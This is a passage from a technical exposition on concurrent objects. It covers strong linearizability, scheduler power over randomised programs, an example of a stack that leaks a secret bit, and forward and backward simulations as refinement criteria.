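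With atomic snapshots, the lowest possible average is −1, or 0 if the scheduler cannot act between the coin flip and the write that follows. With the algorithm, even a scheduler with this restriction can reach −2. It delays the write of 0, which comes with a stored snapshot whose sum is 2. If the coin gives −8, the scheduler lets the reader finish before the write of 0, and the sum is 2 − 8 = −6. If the coin gives 8, it lets the write happen first, and the reader returns the stored snapshot.

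### Orders that only grow

Golab and colleagues define a stricter condition, *strong linearizability*. A *linearization* of a run is an order in which its operations could have taken effect one at a time. It contains all the operations that have returned and possibly some that have not. An implementation is strongly linearizable if we can assign a linearization to every finite run so that extending the run can only add operations to the end of its linearization.

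Vidyasankar's register fails this condition. Consider the run up to the coin flip, when the write of 2 has returned and the read has not. The linearization must contain the write of 2, which leaves two possibilities:

- The read comes before the write of 2. It must then return 1 in every continuation, but it returns 0 if c is 0.
- The read comes after the write of 2 or is not there yet. It can then never return 1, but it does if c is 2.

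Golab and colleagues prove that replacing atomic objects with strongly linearizable ones gives a scheduler that sees every coin flip immediately no extra power over the program. Conversely, whenever such a scheduler gains no power, the runs it produces are strongly linearizable.

Golab and colleagues show that no general condition of this kind works for a weaker scheduler, one that cannot step in between a coin flip and the same process's next operation. For some programs, replacing atomic counters that can go up and down with natural implementations, built from reads, writes and the paired instructions load-linked and store-conditional, always gives this scheduler more power. They conclude that a randomised algorithm is easier to repair if its designers assumed the stronger scheduler from the start.

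### A stack that reveals a bit

Attiya and Enea show that a linearizable object can also break secrecy. Their program has three threads that share a stack:

```
thread 1:  push 0;  low1 := pop
thread 2:  push 1;  low2 := pop
thread 3:  wait until both pushes have returned;  push 2;  high := secret bit
```

No scheduler should be able to force low1 to equal high in every run. A scheduler may base its decisions on everything that has happened so far, including the secret.

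With an atomic stack, no scheduler can do this. A pop that happens before thread 3 reads the secret cannot depend on the secret. If both pops happen after the read, 2 is already on top of the stack, so the pops return 2 and one of the values below it. If the pushes happened in the order 0, 1, 2, low1 is 1 or 2, and it differs from high when the secret is 0.

The linearizable stack in the example works much like the Herlihy–Wing queue, except that a pop reads how far the array is in use and then goes down from there instead of up from slot 0. The scheduler proceeds as follows:

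1. Threads 1 and 2 push 0 and 1, in that order.
2. Both threads start their pops and read how far the array is in use, and then the scheduler pauses them.
3. Thread 3 pushes 2 and reads the secret.
4. If the secret is 1, thread 1 finishes its pop first and gets 1. If the secret is 0, thread 2 finishes first and gets 1, so thread 1 gets 0.

Neither pop finds the 2, because it lies above the point where they start. In every run, low1 equals the secret.

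### Schedulers and forward simulations

Attiya and Enea then ask which objects can safely replace others in such programs. They consider *deterministic* schedulers, which decide every step of the object but leave open the program's own choices, such as the result of a coin flip. One object *strongly observationally refines* another if, for every deterministic scheduler with the first object, there is a deterministic scheduler with the second that makes every program produce the same set of traces of its own actions.

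This condition preserves every hyperproperty that holds under all deterministic schedulers. Suppose a program has such a hyperproperty when it uses the second object. When the program uses the first object instead, any scheduler produces the same set of traces as some scheduler does with the second, so that set also has the hyperproperty.

Their main theorem is that one object strongly observationally refines another if and only if there is a forward simulation from the first to the second, with calls and returns as the visible actions. An object is strongly linearizable if and only if there is a forward simulation from it to the atomic object.

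The theorem is consistent with the example of the secret bit, even though a refinement mapping is also a forward simulation. In Attiya and Enea's setting, a hyperproperty must hold under every scheduler, and the scheduler chooses the specification's output. One scheduler always picks the output that equals the secret, so the specification does not keep the secret in this sense, and the implementation does not lose a property that the specification had.

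To prove that a forward simulation is enough, we take a scheduler for the first object and build one for the second. The new scheduler copies every action of the program. For every step of the first object, it performs the matching steps that condition F2 provides. These steps depend only on what has happened so far, so the scheduler can choose them as it goes.

The proof of the converse uses a program that, before each step of the object, outputs the set of all sequences of calls and returns that will be possible after the step. The scheduler ensures that every output is correct. By assumption, some scheduler for the second object produces the same outputs. Once we fix that scheduler, the outputs determine the state of the second object. The system is therefore deterministic, and a forward simulation always exists for a deterministic specification.

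A backward simulation gives no such guarantee. Schellhorn and colleagues proved that every linearizable object has a backward simulation to its atomic version, provided both machines record their calls and returns. Vidyasankar's register therefore has one to the atomic register, yet the average changes from 1 to 1/2. A backward simulation determines the state before the coin flip from the state after it. If the reader returned 0, the read had not yet taken effect at the time of the flip, and if it returned 1, it already had. This can explain a finished run, but a scheduler for the atomic register would have to know the result of the coin flip in advance.

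Because forward simulations compose, one can check several objects separately and then use them together. One can also replace the parts of a strongly linearizable object with strongly linearizable versions. Golab and colleagues had proved similar facts with more effort.

### Calls that never return

Attiya and Enea consider only finite traces. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) shows that the theorem fails when runs may be infinite. Its example is an operation that adds a number to a shared variable and returns the old value. The implementation loads the variable, tries to store the sum, and starts again if the store fails.

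In this version of the instructions, a thread's store fails if another thread has performed a load since the first thread's load. A scheduler can therefore alternate the loads of two threads so that neither call ever returns. With an atomic object, any scheduler that keeps choosing possible steps must eventually let both calls return. A forward simulation still exists because the atomic object can match each failed attempt by doing nothing.

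Derrick and colleagues solve this much as CompCert solves the same problem with the disappearing loop, using a measure that must decrease whenever the atomic object takes no step. They call a forward simulation with such a measure *progressive* and prove that it implies strong observational refinement. In *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation Is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022) weaken the progress condition and prove that the resulting simulation is equivalent to strong observational refinement for finite and infinite traces.

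### When no strongly linearizable version exists

Programmers cannot always avoid the problem by choosing a strongly linearizable object. *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, Castañeda and Enea, 2025) shows that, for four or more processes, no queue built from *interfering* instructions is both strongly linearizable and *lock-free*, meaning that some operation always completes as long as processes keep taking steps. Instructions are interfering if, for any two of them, either they have the same effect in either order or one overwrites the other. Reads, writes, swaps and fetch-and-add are all interfering, and they are enough to build the Herlihy–Wing queue.

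In the proof, three processes each enqueue their own number, and a fourth dequeues once after at least one enqueue has returned. At the start, the dequeue could return any of the three numbers. Once an enqueue has returned, strong linearizability fixes the result, because the linearization already contains either the dequeue or a first element, and no enqueue added later can come before that element.

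So there must be a last moment at which the result is still open, when a step by one process, P, would lead to one result and a step by another, Q, to a different one. If the two steps access different memory cells or have the same effect in either order, the other two processes read the same values from memory whichever step came first. If P's step overwrites Q's, they read the same values whether or not Q took its step. The third enqueuer can then finish alone, and the dequeuer gets the same number in both cases, which is a contradiction.

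This result does not apply to the compare-and-exchange instruction, since known constructions use it to build a strongly linearizable version of any object. Attiya, Castañeda and Enea also mention a weaker condition, *decisive linearizability*, which allows new operations to go anywhere in the order as long as the old ones keep their relative order.

Another solution is to reason about the program with a different specification. For the simplified snapshot algorithm, Attiya and Enea use a specification in which a read takes several snapshots, each in a single step, and then returns any of them. This is close to the second specification that Lamport and Merz wrote. There is a forward simulation from the algorithm to Attiya and Enea's specification, so any hyperproperty that the program has with this specification also holds with the algorithm, if we consider only finite traces. For the Herlihy–Wing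 queue, the partial orders of Bouajjani and colleagues can be used in the same way.

*A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects* constructs a universal object for each sequential specification whose operations always have exactly one possible result. The object stores the record of calls and returns and one linearization of it. Whenever an operation takes effect, the object may replace this linearization with any other that fits the record and preserves the results already chosen. An object is linearizable exactly when there is a forward simulation from it to the universal object. By Attiya and Enea's theorem, a hyperproperty proved for a program using the universal object holds when the program uses any linearizable object with the same specification, again for finite traces.

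If we group objects that simulate each other, the groups form a *lattice*, meaning that any two have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The universal object is at the top, and an object whose calls never return is at the bottom. The bottom object is linearizable and leaks no secrets, but it is useless, so a comparison of this kind must separately require that calls return. The Herlihy–Wing queue is below the time-stamped queue, so replacing the time-stamped queue with the Herlihy–Wing queue gives a scheduler no new power over finite traces, but the reverse replacement can.

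### Asking the implementation a question

A refinement mapping f also lets us ask about a single moment of a run. If a question has an answer in every state of the specification, whether yes or no or a number, we can answer it for a state s of the implementation by answering it for f(s).

In the averages example, suppose B, which keeps the list, implements A, which keeps a count and a sum. In A, num is the number of inputs the machine has averaged. When B has received 3 and −2 but has not yet output the second average, its list contains two numbers. The mapping leaves out the pending one, so num is 1.

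The mapping sends each run of the implementation to a run of the specification, so some facts about the answers carry over. If the answer is yes in every reachable state of the specification, it is also yes in every reachable state of the implementation. If no step of the specification lowers a number, no step of the implementation does either, so B's answer to the question above never goes down.

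A refinement mapping need not preserve answers to questions about what could happen next. In the example with the secret, the output can still become 1 from every initial state of the specification. Since the mapping is the identity, carrying this answer over would imply the same for the implementation, but the implementation cannot output 1 when its secret is 0.

### Several answers, or a guess

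A simulation may link one implementation state to several specification states, and the same question can have different answers in those states. When Late has displayed 0, the backward simulation links its state to two states of Early. The first bit is 0 in both, but the second bit is 1 in one and 0 in the other.

If the machines choose their bits at random, we can use Hasuo's version of backward simulation for probabilistic automata, which links each implementation state to a probability distribution over specification states. Suppose Early starts with two fair coin flips already made, while Late flips a fair coin before each display. After Late displays 0, the simulation gives each of the two linked states of Early probability 1/2, so the second bit is 1 with probability 1/2.

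Adding variables gives a single answer again, but that answer depends on more than the original state. If A implements B, A's state doesn't determine the first input, because different lists can have the same count and sum. A history variable can record the first input for the proof, and a running program could store it too.

A running program cannot store a prophecy in this way. Suppose the averages machine that may undo an input has just received 3. In the specification, which never undoes anything, an input is pending if the prophecy variable predicts an output but not if it predicts an undo. The program has no such variable, and its state does not determine whether an input is pending until it produces an output or undoes the 3. If the run stops before then, both answers are consistent with everything that happened.

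### When two mappings disagree

Different refinement mappings may also give different answers. If the specification is deterministic, this cannot happen in reachable states. The argument combines two facts from Lynch and Vaandrager:

1. Let s be a reachable state of the implementation, and take a run that leads to it. Any refinement mapping f sends this run to a run of the specification with the same trace that ends in f(s).
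2. In a deterministic specification, a finite trace leads to at most one state. Another mapping g sends the same run to a run with the same trace, so g(s) = f(s).

The mappings f and g may differ in unreachable states. The argument also does not show that a mapping exists. For example, the machine that keeps the list of inputs is deterministic, but there is no mapping to it from the machine that keeps only the count and the sum.

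For a specification that is not deterministic, consider a shop. In the specification, an order arrives, an internal step approves it, and then the shop delivers the goods. Only the arrival and the delivery are visible. The implementation has two internal steps between them, in which it checks the stock and prints a label. Both of these mappings are valid:

| The implementation has just | Mapping f | Mapping g |
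|---|---|---|
| received the order | waiting | waiting |
| checked the stock | approved | waiting |
| printed the label | approved | approved |
| delivered the goods | delivered | delivered |

Under f, the stock check is the approval and printing the label is a stuttering step, while g reverses these roles. After the stock check, the shop has therefore approved the order under f but not under g. No trace can show which is correct, because after the order arrives, the specification may be in either state without any further visible event.

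A specification that restricts its internal state less allows more mappings. In the extreme case, an internal variable may start at any value and change to any value at every step without affecting anything else. A mapping can then give this variable any values, so an answer about it reveals nothing about the implementation.

We can make the shop's answer unique by making the approval visible in both machines. The author of the implementation then has to decide which step performs the approval, and the trace determines the specification's state.
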